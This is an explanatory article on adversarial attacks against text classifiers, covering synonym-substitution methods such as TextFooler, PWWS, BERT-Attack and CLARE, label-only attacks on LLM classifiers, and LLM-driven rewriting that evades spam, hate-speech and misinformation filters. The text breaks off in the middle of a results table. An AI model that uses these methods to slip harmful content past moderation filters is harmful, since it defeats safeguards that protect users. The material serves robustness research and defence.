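# Word substitution and injected sentences: adversarial attacks on text classifiers

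## What a text classifier does and what counts as attacking it

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Mail services use classifiers to identify spam, websites use them to find toxic comments, and companies use them to count favourable and unfavourable reviews. Classifiers make mistakes on ordinary text, but an attacker can often cause a particular mistake by editing the text, for example by replacing a word with a synonym or an antonym, or by adding a sentence. Researchers call this an adversarial attack, and the edited text an adversarial example. The attacker edits the text after the classifier has been trained and put into use. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, call this evasion and distinguish it from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data.

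### From text to label

A neural network calculates with numbers, so a neural text classifier first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up an embedding, a list of numbers, for each. Training gives similar embeddings to words that appear in similar contexts. Antonyms such as "fast" and "slow" also appear in similar contexts, so a word's nearest neighbours can include its opposite, as Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) point out in their survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*.

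The standard example of a trained encoder, a network that turns a text into such numbers and then into a label, is BERT, a Google model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *BERT*. It passes the embeddings through a stack of layers (12 in the smaller version), and each layer updates every token's numbers with information from the tokens on both sides of it. A special marker stands in front of every text, and its numbers at the last layer, 768 of them in the smaller version, serve as a summary of the whole. To build a classifier with K labels, one adds a single layer of weights that turns the summary into K scores, z_1 to z_K. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

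p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The classifier's answer is the label with the highest probability. Suppose a film review scores 2.0 for "positive" and 0.5 for "negative", which gives probabilities of about 82% and 18%. If an edit moves the scores to 1.2 and 1.3, the probabilities become 47.5% and 52.5%, and the label changes to "negative". An edit that moves the scores only halfway leaves the label unchanged but still changes the probabilities, which makes it much easier to search for an edit that works.

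BERT's weights come from two rounds of training. In the first, the model learns to fill in words that researchers have hidden in books and Wikipedia articles. The second, called fine-tuning, adjusts all the weights using texts that people have labelled for a specific task. A spam filter and a review classifier built on BERT are therefore separate models, though they start from the same weights.

A large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, can classify text without this second round of training. The user writes a prompt that lists the permitted labels and includes the document, and the model generates a label. The LLM receives the instructions and the document as one sequence of words and may confuse them, whereas a fine-tuned encoder receives no instructions.

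Whether a fine-tuned encoder or an LLM works better depends on the task. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, compared three fine-tuned encoders with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since superseded, on four standard datasets. On film reviews, the best LLM set-up scored a macro-F1 (an accuracy-like score that gives every label equal weight) of 96.5 and the best encoder 94.8. On sorting news into four topics, the encoders led by 94.6 to 91.4. Prices differed much more than scores, with a million film reviews costing $12 to $33 with an encoder and $843 to $2,120 with an LLM. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) similarly reports that most LLMs matched or beat a fine-tuned encoder on sentiment but did worse on genre and topic. There are good reasons to deploy either kind, so an account of attacks has to cover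 both.

### Two ways for the answer to be wrong

A text classifier gives a text x a label f(x). The true label, O(x), is the one a careful human reader would give the text as it now stands. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) define the attacker's aim as editing x, within some permitted set of edits, to produce a text x' for which f(x') ≠ O(x').

Suppose the classifier labels the original text correctly, so f(x) = O(x). An edit is a meaning-preserving attack if it changes the classifier's answer but not the true label (f(x') ≠ f(x) but O(x') = O(x)). It is a meaning-changing attack if it changes the true label but not the classifier's answer (O(x') ≠ O(x) but f(x') = f(x)). With two labels, these are the only ways f and O can disagree after the edit. With three or more, both could change, to labels that differ from each other, and neither definition covers that case.

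Chen and colleagues give an example of each, using a BERT model that classifies whether two questions are duplicates. Both questions are about the difference between analog and digital systems, in slightly different words, and the model assigns a 92.2% probability to "duplicate".

- Meaning-preserving: changing "digital" to "digitized" in one question turns the answer into "non-duplicate", at 92.3%.
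- Meaning-changing: changing "difference" to "sameness" in one question leaves the answer at "duplicate", now at 97.6%.

The second edit made the model more confident in an answer that had just become wrong.

This pair of failures has several names. Chen and colleagues use fickle and obstinate, others use oversensitive and overstable, and papers on images tend to use sensitivity and invariance. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) treats them as complementary failures, which remain distinct as long as every edit below a certain size leaves the true label unchanged. In text, that condition fails even for the smallest word-level edits, since both edits in the example replace only one word.

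Injecting an irrelevant sentence, or distractor, does not alter a text's true label, so a distractor that changes the classifier's answer counts as a meaning-preserving attack under the definitions above. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, nonetheless attribute the success of their distractors to overstability, because the models failed to distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares words with it. They use the term for the weakness that causes the error, while the definitions above classify attacks by whether the true label or the classifier's answer changes.

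### Why text is not like images

Much of the theory behind these attacks comes from work on images and is hard to apply to text. The usual formulation, set out in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), is to find the x' with the smallest distance ‖x − x'‖ to the original x that gets a different label. Pixel values are continuous, so subtracting one image from another gives a distance, and calculus gives the direction in which to change each pixel. Words, however, are discrete, so there is no way to change a word by 1%, and there is no agreed distance between two sentences. One can change a word's embedding instead, but Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* that the resulting numbers may not match any word.

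Text edits are also visible. An attacker can alter an image so slightly that nobody sees the difference, but *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, by the developers of the open-source attack toolkit TextAttack, points out that two texts cannot be indistinguishable without being identical. Attacks below the level of words can be an exception. Roth and colleagues describe one that uses invisible characters and look-alike letters from other alphabets. Visibility matters less if nobody compares the edited text with the original, but a fair edit still cannot be defined as one too small to notice.

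The most awkward difference between text and images is that a single word can reverse a text's meaning. Adding "never" to "I would recommend this hotel" changes the true label. An attacker on images can limit the change to each pixel and safely assume that a picture of a cat still shows a cat. An attacker on text who wants to preserve the meaning has to check it separately. Since no program computes O, the published methods use a similarity constraint, an automatic test meant to ensure that the edited text means the same as the original. This test can fail. For example, Chen and colleagues note that a list of synonyms may replace "race" with "competition" even in "the whole race of human kind".

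### What the attacker knows and does

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the classifier's weights and can use them to compute gradients, which estimate how much each candidate replacement would increase the classifier's error. Roth and colleagues explain that one backward pass through the network is enough to rank all the candidates, though only approximately. Some attacks use this ranking to choose the best few candidates and then test those directly.

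Attackers without the model's weights are limited to black-box attacks, which are easier if the classifier returns probabilities. The attacker can then edit the text, submit it and see whether the probability of the right label fell. Each submission is called a query. If the classifier returns only the label, most edits produce no visible change, and the attacker cannot tell an edit that nearly worked from one that had no effect. One of Jia and Liang's search procedures needed the model's probabilities because a search guided only by the model's answer went through long stretches where no edit showed progress. An attacker who cannot query the target at all can still develop edits on a substitute model and hope that they transfer to the target. Biggio and Roli point out that even this attacker can guess roughly what kind of data the classifier was trained on if they know what it is for.

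A fine-tuned encoder produces a probability for every label, which its operator can publish or withhold. According to Valdes Gonzalez, commercial interfaces to LLMs typically return only a label or a provider-specific substitute for a probability. An outsider attacking an LLM classifier will therefore often see only labels.

Whatever the attacker knows, the attack itself has a standard anatomy. TextAttack, which reimplements 24 published attacks, builds each of them from four parts:

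1. The goal says when the attack has succeeded. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attack requires a particular one. With two labels these come to the same thing.
2. The permitted edits (TextAttack calls them transformations) say what the attacker may do to the text, such as replacing a word with an entry from a thesaurus, deleting a character or inserting a phrase.
3. The constraints throw out edited texts that break the rules. They might cap the share of words changed, require a replacement to be the same part of speech, or demand a minimum score from a model that compares sentences for similarity.
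4. The search method decides which edits to try and in what order. A common choice is greedy: estimate how much the answer depends on each word, then replace words from the most important downwards until the label flips.

TextFooler, a synonym attack from 2019, follows this scheme, as do many attacks that differ from it in only one part. Sentence injection fits too, where the permitted edit is adding one sentence and the constraint is that the sentence must not affect the right answer. The scheme fits less well when the attacker trains a second model to write adversarial texts outright, so Roth and colleagues leave such attacks out of their survey.

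### Measuring success

Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 texts right. The attacker skips the 100 that are already wrong and flips the classifier's answer on 540 of the 900. The attack success rate is 540/900, or 60%. Accuracy under attack is the share of all texts that the classifier still gets right after the attack, which is 360/1,000, or 36%. It equals the original accuracy times the share of attacks that failed (0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36), so two classifiers with the same attack success rate can have different accuracy under attack. A weaker classifier that starts with 600 right answers and has the same 60% attack success rate ends up at 24%.

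A real case from TextAttack has the same structure. The developers attacked an older type of neural network, trained to label film reviews, by scrambling characters within words. The network classified 157 of 200 reviews correctly before the attack. The attack flipped 128 of those 157, a success rate of 81.5%, which reduced the network's accuracy on the 200 reviews to 14.5%. On average, a successful attack took about 33 queries and changed 15.5% of the words, or roughly three words in a text of about 19.

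An attack that changes a text's meaning, and so its true label, succeeds when the classifier's answer stays the same. Accuracy under attack must then use the new true label.

A success rate means little unless the reader also knows the attack's constraints and how much searching it did. If one attack flips the labels of 60% of texts and another 80%, the second may have a better search or better edits, or it may only have been allowed replacements that the first ruled out. TextAttack therefore advises against comparing published attacks directly. A low success rate may also only mean that the search stopped early. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked models that assign a text a score instead of a label, such as those that rank search results. They allowed up to 512 search steps with 256 candidate texts at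 each, over 130,000 in all, and found that smaller budgets could make a model look more robust than it was.

### From spam filters to neural networks

Biggio and Roli trace the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam message past a filter while keeping it readable. The filters were linear classifiers, which give each word a fixed weight and add up the weights. Spammers misspelled the words that counted against them and added words typical of legitimate mail. These tactics were forerunners of today's word substitution and sentence injection, respectively.

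Interest grew sharply from 2014, after Szegedy and colleagues showed that imperceptible changes to an image could fool a deep neural network. Biggio and Roli complain, with some justice, that many later papers date the whole field from that result and rediscover what spam researchers already knew. Zhang and colleagues credit Jia and Liang with the first attack on a neural network for text, published in 2017. Jia and Liang's method, AddSent, added a sentence to a paragraph to mislead systems that answer questions about it. In the same year, Ebrahimi and colleagues published HotFlip, which uses gradients to pick the replacements that will change a neural classifier's label.

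## Replacing words with synonyms to change the classifier's answer

An attacker looks for synonyms that a human reader would accept in place of the original words but that the classifier scores differently. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which many later researchers used as their baseline. TextFooler needs the classifier's probabilities but not its weights.

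### How TextFooler works

TextFooler first finds out which words the classifier's answer depends on. It deletes one word at a time, submits the shortened text and records how the probabilities change. Let F_Y(X) be the probability that the classifier gives to the right label Y on the text X, and let X∖w be the same text without the word w. The importance of w is then

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)

If deleting w is enough to switch the answer to another label Z, the formula also counts the rise in Z's probability:

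I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)]

With only two labels, one probability rises by as much as the other falls, so the score of such a word doubles. Scoring a text of n words this way takes n queries, plus one for the original text.

The attack then proceeds as follows:

1. Rank the words by importance and drop stop words such as "the" and "when", whose replacement would wreck the grammar.
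2. Take the most important remaining word and look up its nearest neighbours in a table of word embeddings. Keep at most 50, all with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original word. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.)
3. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word.
4. Put each remaining candidate into the text and compare the result with the original, using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a Google model that turns a whole sentence into one list of numbers. Discard candidates that score below a set threshold.
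5. Submit the surviving versions to the classifier. If any of them changes the label, choose the one most similar to the original text and stop.
6. If none does, keep the candidate that lowers the right label's probability the most, provided it lowers it at all, and return to step 2 with the next word.

The search is greedy. It handles each word once and never goes back, so it can miss two replacements that only work together. Step 4 is also ambiguous. Jin and colleagues describe comparing each candidate text with the original, but their pseudocode compares it with the latest edited version. Under the second reading, a series of small shifts in meaning could each pass the test but add up to a large one.

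### Why the synonyms come from special embeddings

Step 2 would work badly with ordinary embeddings, which often place a word close to its opposite. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha et al., 2016) gives examples from GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings. The five nearest neighbours of "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive", and the nearest neighbour of "east" is "west". If an attack replaced "expensive" with "inexpensive" and the classifier changed its answer, the new answer would probably be right, but the attacker would record a success.

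Mrkšić and colleagues' remedy, counter-fitting, adjusts existing embeddings using lists of known synonyms and antonyms. Write d for the distance between two words before the adjustment and d′ for the distance after it, where distance means 1 minus the cosine similarity. The procedure minimises the sum of three penalties:

- for each pair of antonyms, max(0, 1 − d′), which disappears once the two embeddings are at least at right angles;
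- for each pair of synonyms, max(0, d′), which disappears only when they point the same way;
- for each pair of words that were close to begin with, max(0, d′ − d), which discourages the adjustment from pulling them apart.

The third penalty preserves what the embeddings had already captured about words on neither the synonym nor the antonym list. Mrkšić and colleagues used 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs for a vocabulary of about 76,000 words, and the adjustment took under two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards, the neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". Their best embeddings reached a rank correlation of 0.74 with human ratings of how similar two words are, compared with an average of 0.78 for an individual human rater.

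Some word pairs were still rated far too similar, such as "groom" and "bride" or "dinner" and "breakfast". All four words are nouns, so TextFooler's part-of-speech check would let both pairs through, and only the sentence comparison could catch them.

### A worked example

Jin and colleagues used TextFooler to attack a line from a film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." An LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads a text word by word, labelled the original line negative. After TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", the LSTM labelled it positive.

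The following walk-through ends with the same three replacements, but its probabilities, similarity scores and rejected candidates are invented. Suppose the classifier starts with a probability of 0.90 for "negative". TextFooler deletes each of the 12 words in turn. No deletion changes the label, so the shorter formula applies, and three words score clearly higher than the rest.

| Word | P(negative) without it | Importance | P(negative) with each candidate |
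|---|---|---|---|
| contrived | 0.55 | 0.35 | engineered 0.68, manufactured 0.75, artificial 0.88 |
| situations | 0.74 | 0.16 | circumstances 0.56, conditions 0.61 |
| totally | 0.78 | 0.12 | entirely 0.44, fully 0.47, completely 0.53 |

TextFooler begins with "contrived". None of the candidates brings the probability below 0.5, so it keeps "engineered", which comes closest. Substituting "circumstances" then lowers the probability to 0.56. For "totally", both "entirely" and "fully" change the label. "Entirely" lowers the probability further, but TextFooler chooses among candidates that change the label only by similarity to the original sentence. If the sentence with "fully" scores 0.93 and the one with "entirely" scores 0.91, it chooses "fully".

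The classifier now gives "positive" a probability of 0.53, which makes the attack as successful as a probability of 0.99 would. The attack has changed 3 of 12 words and used 21 queries: one for the original, 12 for the deletions and 8 for the candidates.

### What TextFooler achieved

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each of five datasets: single sentences from film reviews (MR), whole film reviews (IMDB), Yelp reviews, news items sorted into four topics (AG's News) and news articles labelled real or fake. The table gives their results for BERT, with success rates calculated from the two accuracies.

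| Dataset (average length) | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (20 words) | 86.0% | 11.5% | 87% | 16.7% | 166 |
| AG's News (43) | 94.2% | 12.5% | 87% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Yelp (152) | 97.0% | 6.6% | 93% | 13.9% | 827 |
| IMDB (215) | 90.9% | 13.6% | 85% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Fake news (885) | 97.8% | 19.3% | 80% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

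These figures count every changed label as a success, even if a human reader would say the meaning had changed too. Older networks did even worse than BERT. On whole film reviews, TextFooler reduced the accuracy of a convolutional network, which detects short telltale phrases, from 89.2% to zero by changing 3.5% of the words, or seven or eight in an average review.

Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the fake-news classifier call a real article fake, but much harder to make it call a fake article real. Someone trying to get false stories past a filter needs the second kind of error, so the overall 80% success rate probably overstates the danger from that attacker.

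The attack depends heavily on the ranking step. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT still classified 68.3% of the film-review sentences correctly, compared with 11.5% under the full attack. On news topics, the figures were 80.8% and 12.5%. Most synonym replacements therefore leave BERT's answer unchanged, and the attack has to find the few exceptions.

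Texts edited to fool one model often failed to fool another. BERT correctly classified 90.2% of the film reviews that TextFooler had edited to fool the convolutional network, and the convolutional network correctly classified 84.1% of those edited to fool BERT. The edits transferred better when the task was judging whether one sentence follows from another, where accuracy on texts edited to fool another model ranged from 49% to 68%. For film reviews at least, the attack loses most of its effectiveness if the attacker cannot query the target model.

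### Synonyms from a dictionary

The attacks that followed or appeared alongside TextFooler mostly keep its basic method but change where the candidate replacements come from or how the search orders the words. PWWS (probability weighted word saliency), introduced in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019), takes synonyms from WordNet, a large hand-built database of English words. It also replaces names, for example swapping a place name for the one that occurs most often in texts with other labels, which keeps the grammar intact but changes the facts.

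PWWS measures two things for every word. The saliency S(w) is the drop in the right label's probability when the classifier sees an unknown word in place of w. ΔP(w) is the drop that the best available synonym for w achieves. PWWS then ranks the words by

H(w) = softmax(S)(w) × ΔP(w)

where the softmax turns the saliencies of all the words in the text into positive weights that sum to 1. TextFooler's ranking can put a word first even if no synonym for it does any damage. In PWWS a word must both matter to the answer and have an effective replacement to reach the top.

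On whole film reviews, PWWS reduced a convolutional network's accuracy from 86.6% to 5.5% by changing only 3.8% of the words. Ren and colleagues also tested a version that chose synonyms in the same way but worked through each text from beginning to end. It reduced accuracy to 10.0% but changed 15.1% of the words. Random selection had failed in TextFooler's test, where Jin and colleagues held the number of changes fixed. Without that limit, an attacker who ignores importance can still succeed by changing more words, so a good ranking mainly reduces the number of changes needed.

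PWWS was much less effective on tasks with more than two labels. The convolutional network still classified 56.7% of news items correctly under attack, down from 90.6%. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) still follows the same outline. It uses LIME, a tool for explaining individual predictions, to choose which words to replace, and takes the synonyms from WordNet.

### Synonyms from a language model

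Dictionaries and word embeddings offer the same candidate replacements for a word regardless of its context, so some candidates match the wrong sense. Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler changed "shows" to "testify" in "One man shows the ransom money to the other." Several attacks published in 2020 therefore take their candidates from a masked language model such as BERT, which was trained to fill in hidden words using the words around them.

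Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, use one copy of BERT to attack another. Their attack ranks words much as TextFooler does, but masks each word instead of deleting it. To find replacements, it runs BERT on the complete text and takes the words with the highest predicted probability at each position. Li and colleagues give the example "I like the cat", where "dog" would fit just as well if "cat" were masked. Leaving the words visible keeps BERT's suggestions closer to the originals and produces candidates for every position in a single pass through the model. BERT does not separate synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment tasks the attack removes antonyms with a dictionary.

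BERT-Attack reduced the classifier's accuracy on Yelp reviews from 95.6% to 5.1% by changing 4.1% of the words, using 273 queries per text. In the same comparison, TextFooler reduced accuracy to 6.6%, but changed 12.8% of the words and used 743 queries. On fake-news articles, BERT-Attack changed 1.1% of the words, or about ten in an 885-word article.

BAE (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) hides the original word from BERT, which makes unsuitable suggestions more likely. If "good" is hidden in "the food was good", BERT may well suggest "bad". BAE uses the Universal Sentence Encoder and a part-of-speech check to remove such candidates. It can also insert a new word next to an important one. Against a BERT classifier, replacement alone was mostly weaker than TextFooler. It left accuracy at 31% on Yelp reviews, compared with TextFooler's 27%, and at 46% on whole film reviews, compared with 32%. When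 BAE could either replace or insert at each position, accuracy fell to 16% and 22% respectively.

Garg and Ramakrishnan suspect that replacement did poorly because the model proposing the words and the model under attack started from the same weights, so the target already handled the proposed words well. BERT-Attack's results count against this explanation, since it also uses words from BERT to attack BERT, and it outperforms TextFooler. The difference between the two results may come from whether the attack hides the original word from BERT, or from how strictly it filters the candidates.

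Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, present CLARE, which considers three edits at every position in a text. It can replace the word, insert a word after it, or merge it and the next word into one. A masked language model proposes words for each edit, and CLARE keeps those that are likely enough in context and leave the text similar enough to the original. It then finds the edit at each position that most lowers the correct label's probability and applies these edits, starting with the most damaging, until the classifier's label changes. On news topic classification, CLARE succeeded on 79.1% of texts and changed 6.1% of the words. BERT-Attack succeeded on 63.4% with 7.9% changed, and TextFooler on 56.1% with 23.3% changed.

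TextFooler's success rate of 56.1% is far below the 87% implied by Jin and colleagues' own figures for BERT on the same dataset. The two teams trained separate copies of BERT and sampled different texts, and they may have used different similarity thresholds.

### Gradients and genetic search

An attacker who has the classifier's weights can avoid most of the queries. HotFlip, the 2017 attack by Ebrahimi and colleagues, uses what Ren and colleagues describe as the gradients of one-hot input vectors. A one-hot vector is a list with an entry for every item in the vocabulary: 1 for the item that is present and 0 for all the others. Replacing item a with item b changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the classifier's error L changes by approximately

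∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a

One backward pass supplies all these derivatives. The estimate assumes that the error changes linearly, which is reasonable for a tiny step, but replacing a whole word is a large one. When Ren and colleagues chose WordNet synonyms using a similar gradient estimate, the convolutional network's accuracy on film reviews fell to 37.4%. It fell to 10.0% when they went through the words in order and tested the synonyms directly.

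Genetic search uses more queries to explore more combinations of replacements. The attack keeps a population of edited versions of a text and makes new versions mainly from those closest to changing the label. Alzantot and colleagues introduced this approach for text in 2018. As *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (2019) describes it, a mutation replaces a word with the synonym that most lowers the right label's probability, provided that a language model accepts it in context. A crossover combines two edited versions by randomly picking the word at each position from one or the other. The search can therefore keep a replacement that has little effect on its own and later combine it with another, whereas a greedy search might have discarded it. *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (2021) describes a related attack that treats each text as a particle moving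 through the space of possible edits.

The genetic attack performed poorly in Li, Ma and colleagues' comparison. On Yelp reviews, it left the classifier's accuracy at 31.0% and used 6,137 queries per text, over eight times as many as TextFooler. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the search method, because the genetic attack's language-model check left the search with far fewer words to choose from. According to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020), the check removes about 65% of the candidate words on average.

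*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) describes GAversary, a genetic search attack with looser rules than earlier ones. It sets no minimum similarity for substitutes and does not check parts of speech. GAversary stores each version of a text as a short list of changes and starts with versions that contain up to five. It picks words to replace at random, skipping stop words, and uses the four words on either side to find substitutes in counter-fitted embeddings. Singh and colleagues compared it with BAE and with A2T, a 2021 attack that uses gradients to rank the words. The table shows accuracy under each attack for two of their three models.

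| Target and texts | No attack | A2T | BAE | GAversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, film-review sentences | 76.8% | 44.3% | 27.6% | 5.8% |
| BERT, film-review sentences | 84.2% | 59.8% | 36.5% | 19.5% |
| Convolutional network, news topics | 91.6% | 82.2% | 73.9% | 56.9% |
| BERT, news topics | 95.1% | 82.9% | 81.6% | 73.2% |

GAversary reduced accuracy the most in every row, but it also changed more words. For BERT on film reviews, it changed 20.7% of the words and used about 133 queries per text. BAE changed 13.7% and used 63 queries, while A2T changed 12.0% and used only 18 because it uses gradients. Some of GAversary's larger effect on accuracy must come from edits that the other two attacks don't allow.

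The fall from 76.8% to 5.8% is misleading on its own because it is the attack's best result, on short texts and an old type of network. BERT kept most of its accuracy on news topics. Singh and colleagues did not test large language models or include TextFooler, whose published results against BERT on the same two tasks are stronger (11.5% and 12.5%), though on different copies of the model and under different rules. Their study is good evidence that synonym attacks still work on small trained classifiers, but weak evidence that genetic search is the best way to carry them out.

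### Why a synonym can change the answer

Training reinforces any pattern that helps a classifier predict the label, and in film reviews individual words predict it well. If "contrived" appears in hundreds of negative training reviews, the classifier can learn to give that word a lot of weight. "Engineered" may appear in only a handful, some of them praising a well-engineered plot. A human reader would take "engineered situations" to mean much the same as "contrived situations", but the substitution removes a strong signal from the classifier's input and adds a weak or misleading one.

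Good evidence supports the first part of this explanation, that a few words decide the answer. Well-chosen replacements do far more damage than random ones, which do little. Longer texts also don't need proportionately more changes. Li and colleagues conclude from BERT-Attack's success on long reviews that the model's answer tends to depend on only a few of the words in a text, which is not how people read.

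The reasons a substitute works are less certain. Sometimes the substitute is a common word associated with the wrong label. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, a fan of a low-budget film calls it "funny as hell", and PWWS changes "funny" to "laughable". WordNet treats the two as synonyms, but in a review "laughable" is usually an insult, and the classifier's answer changed from 96.7% positive to 74.8% negative. The classifier had learned this usual meaning but failed to use the rest of the text, which is plainly enthusiastic.

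In other cases the substitute is a word that hardly anyone would use there. Garg and Ramakrishnan observe that TextFooler tends to choose complex synonyms. It turned "This film offers many delights and surprises" into "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises". Li, Zhang and colleagues measured the effect with perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a language model to predict. TextFooler's edits raised the average perplexity of news items from 63 to 331. Li, Zhang and colleagues then added a filter that removed candidates that were implausible in context according to GPT-2, a small language model. TextFooler's success rate fell from 56.1% to 23.1% on news and from 77.0% to 34.0% on Yelp reviews, so more than half of its successes had depended on words the filter rejects.

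That result fits the idea that unfamiliar words take the classifier outside what it has learned, but it doesn't prove it, because the filter also left fewer candidates, which makes any attack less effective. BERT's results also support the idea without proving it. Its pretraining covered far more words and contexts than a collection of film reviews contains, and it held up better than the older networks, though still badly.

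CLARE provides the main evidence that ordinary words in sensible places, not just rare words, can cause classifier errors. Its edited news items had a perplexity of only 86, close to that of the originals, yet it succeeded more often than TextFooler. A spelling checker or a filter for unusual words would catch some of TextFooler's output but little of CLARE's.

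## Attacks on large language models used as classifiers

LLM classifiers usually return only labels, so an attacker often can't use TextFooler or similar attacks, which need probabilities. The attacker can still search for synonyms that change the label, or have another language model rewrite the text.

### Synonym attacks that see only the label

A label-only attack typically replaces random words with random synonyms until the label changes, then tries to bring the text back towards the original without losing the wrong label. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack of this kind. After the random start, the attack restores as many original words as it can. It then repeatedly picks a word that is still changed and proposes another synonym for it. It favours versions that read well and stay close to the original, and positions where a change has often flipped the label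 before. It queries the classifier only for the proposals it accepts.

Guo and colleagues attacked BERT and three LLMs, using 500 texts from each dataset. They allowed 50 queries per film-review sentence and 200 per Yelp review.

| Target | Film-review sentences: success rate | Words changed | Yelp reviews: success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.7% | 14.0% | 97.1% | 8.2% |
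| Vicuna (7 billion weights) | 96.6% | 11.4% | 74.7% | 9.8% |
| LLaMA-2 (7 billion weights) | 89.6% | 14.9% | 63.1% | 12.9% |
| A GPT-4o model | 71.7% | 19.8% | 50.7% | 22.3% |

On short sentences, the two smaller LLMs were about as easy to fool as BERT. On Yelp reviews, the attacks failed more often against all three LLMs than against BERT. Fooling the GPT-4o model took changes to about 34 words in a typical 152-word review, compared with about 12 for BERT. Changing that many words may well change the review's meaning. Even after the lighter edits that fooled BERT on film-review sentences, ten volunteers gave the edited sentences their original label only 70% of the time.

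The success rates come from the random start, which the other label-only attacks in the comparison also used. A better search for the first wrong label might therefore succeed more often. It is also unclear which GPT model Guo and colleagues attacked. They call it GPT-4o, but the version they list, GPT-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20, has the name of a small text-to-speech model.

In *PivotAttack*, Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) first look for the words that largely determine the label. In the phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline", the label rarely changes as long as "great" and "character" stay, whatever happens to the other words, so the attack replaces those two. Among other targets, they tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small LLM, both with a prompt alone and after fine-tuning. They describe prompted models as highly vulnerable and fine-tuned ones as robust, although their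 attack still outperformed the other attacks on the fine-tuned model.

Specialised classifiers remain easy to attack. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, report success rates above 99% for word-level attacks on misinformation classifiers. Their targets included BERT and an adversarially trained version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) repeats an earlier study of hate-speech detection and finds that TextFooler still gets 96.5% of texts past the Moderation detector, changing 13.4% of the words and using about 296 queries per text. The success rates of 51% to 72% against Guo and colleagues' GPT model are lower, but still far too high for a filter that has to withstand determined attackers.

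### Unguided edits and guided rewrites

PromptAttack (Xu and colleagues, 2023) has an LLM alter a text according to fixed recipes, such as adding typos, inserting random characters, swapping in synonyms or paraphrasing. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) tested it on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, both from 2024. Its success rate ranged from 0% to 1.15%, or at most about one text per dataset. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) likewise cites tests in which many LLMs handled misspellings, scanning errors and synonyms well.

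PromptAttack's recipes ignore why the classifier chose its label. Guo and colleagues' attack used the classifier's answers to guide its synonym replacements and succeeded on at least half the texts. This suggests that guidance matters more than the type of edit. The comparison is loose, though, because Guo and colleagues attacked sentiment and news-topic classifiers, while Sultana and colleagues used spam, abuse and fake news. PromptAttack's near-zero success rate may also be partly due to a limited search.

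Sultana and colleagues designed two attacks in which an LLM works out what to change. The fuller one, Dynamic Deceptor, uses a single LLM with a different prompt for each job:

1. The target classifier labels the original text. If the label is wrong, the attack skips the text.
2. A second prompt asks why the text deserves that label. For a spam message, the explanation might point to the phrase "free offer".
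3. A third prompt turns the explanation into instructions for rewriting this particular text.
4. A fourth prompt carries out the instructions.
5. A fifth prompt rates how similar the rewrite is to the original on a scale from 1 to 10. The minimum was 7 when GPT-4o did the rating and 6 when Llama did.
6. The target classifier labels the rewrite. If the label has changed and the rating is high enough, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise the result, with a new explanation, goes back to step 3, for up to eight rounds.

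Static Deceptor leaves out steps 2 and 3. The LLM that writes the text gets fixed instructions, and the only feedback after each round is whether the label changed and whether the rewrite was similar enough. Static Deceptor costs about a fifth as much per text.

The test set consisted of 100 spam text messages, 100 hateful or offensive tweets, 100 severely toxic comments, 100 political statements rated "Pants on Fire" by fact-checkers, and 300 items from a second spam collection. Every text belonged to the class the classifier was supposed to catch, so the results measure how often an attacker can evade a filter, but not how often an attacker could get an innocent text blocked.

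| Texts | GPT-4o, Dynamic | GPT-4o, Static | Llama-3-70B, Dynamic | Llama-3-70B, Static |
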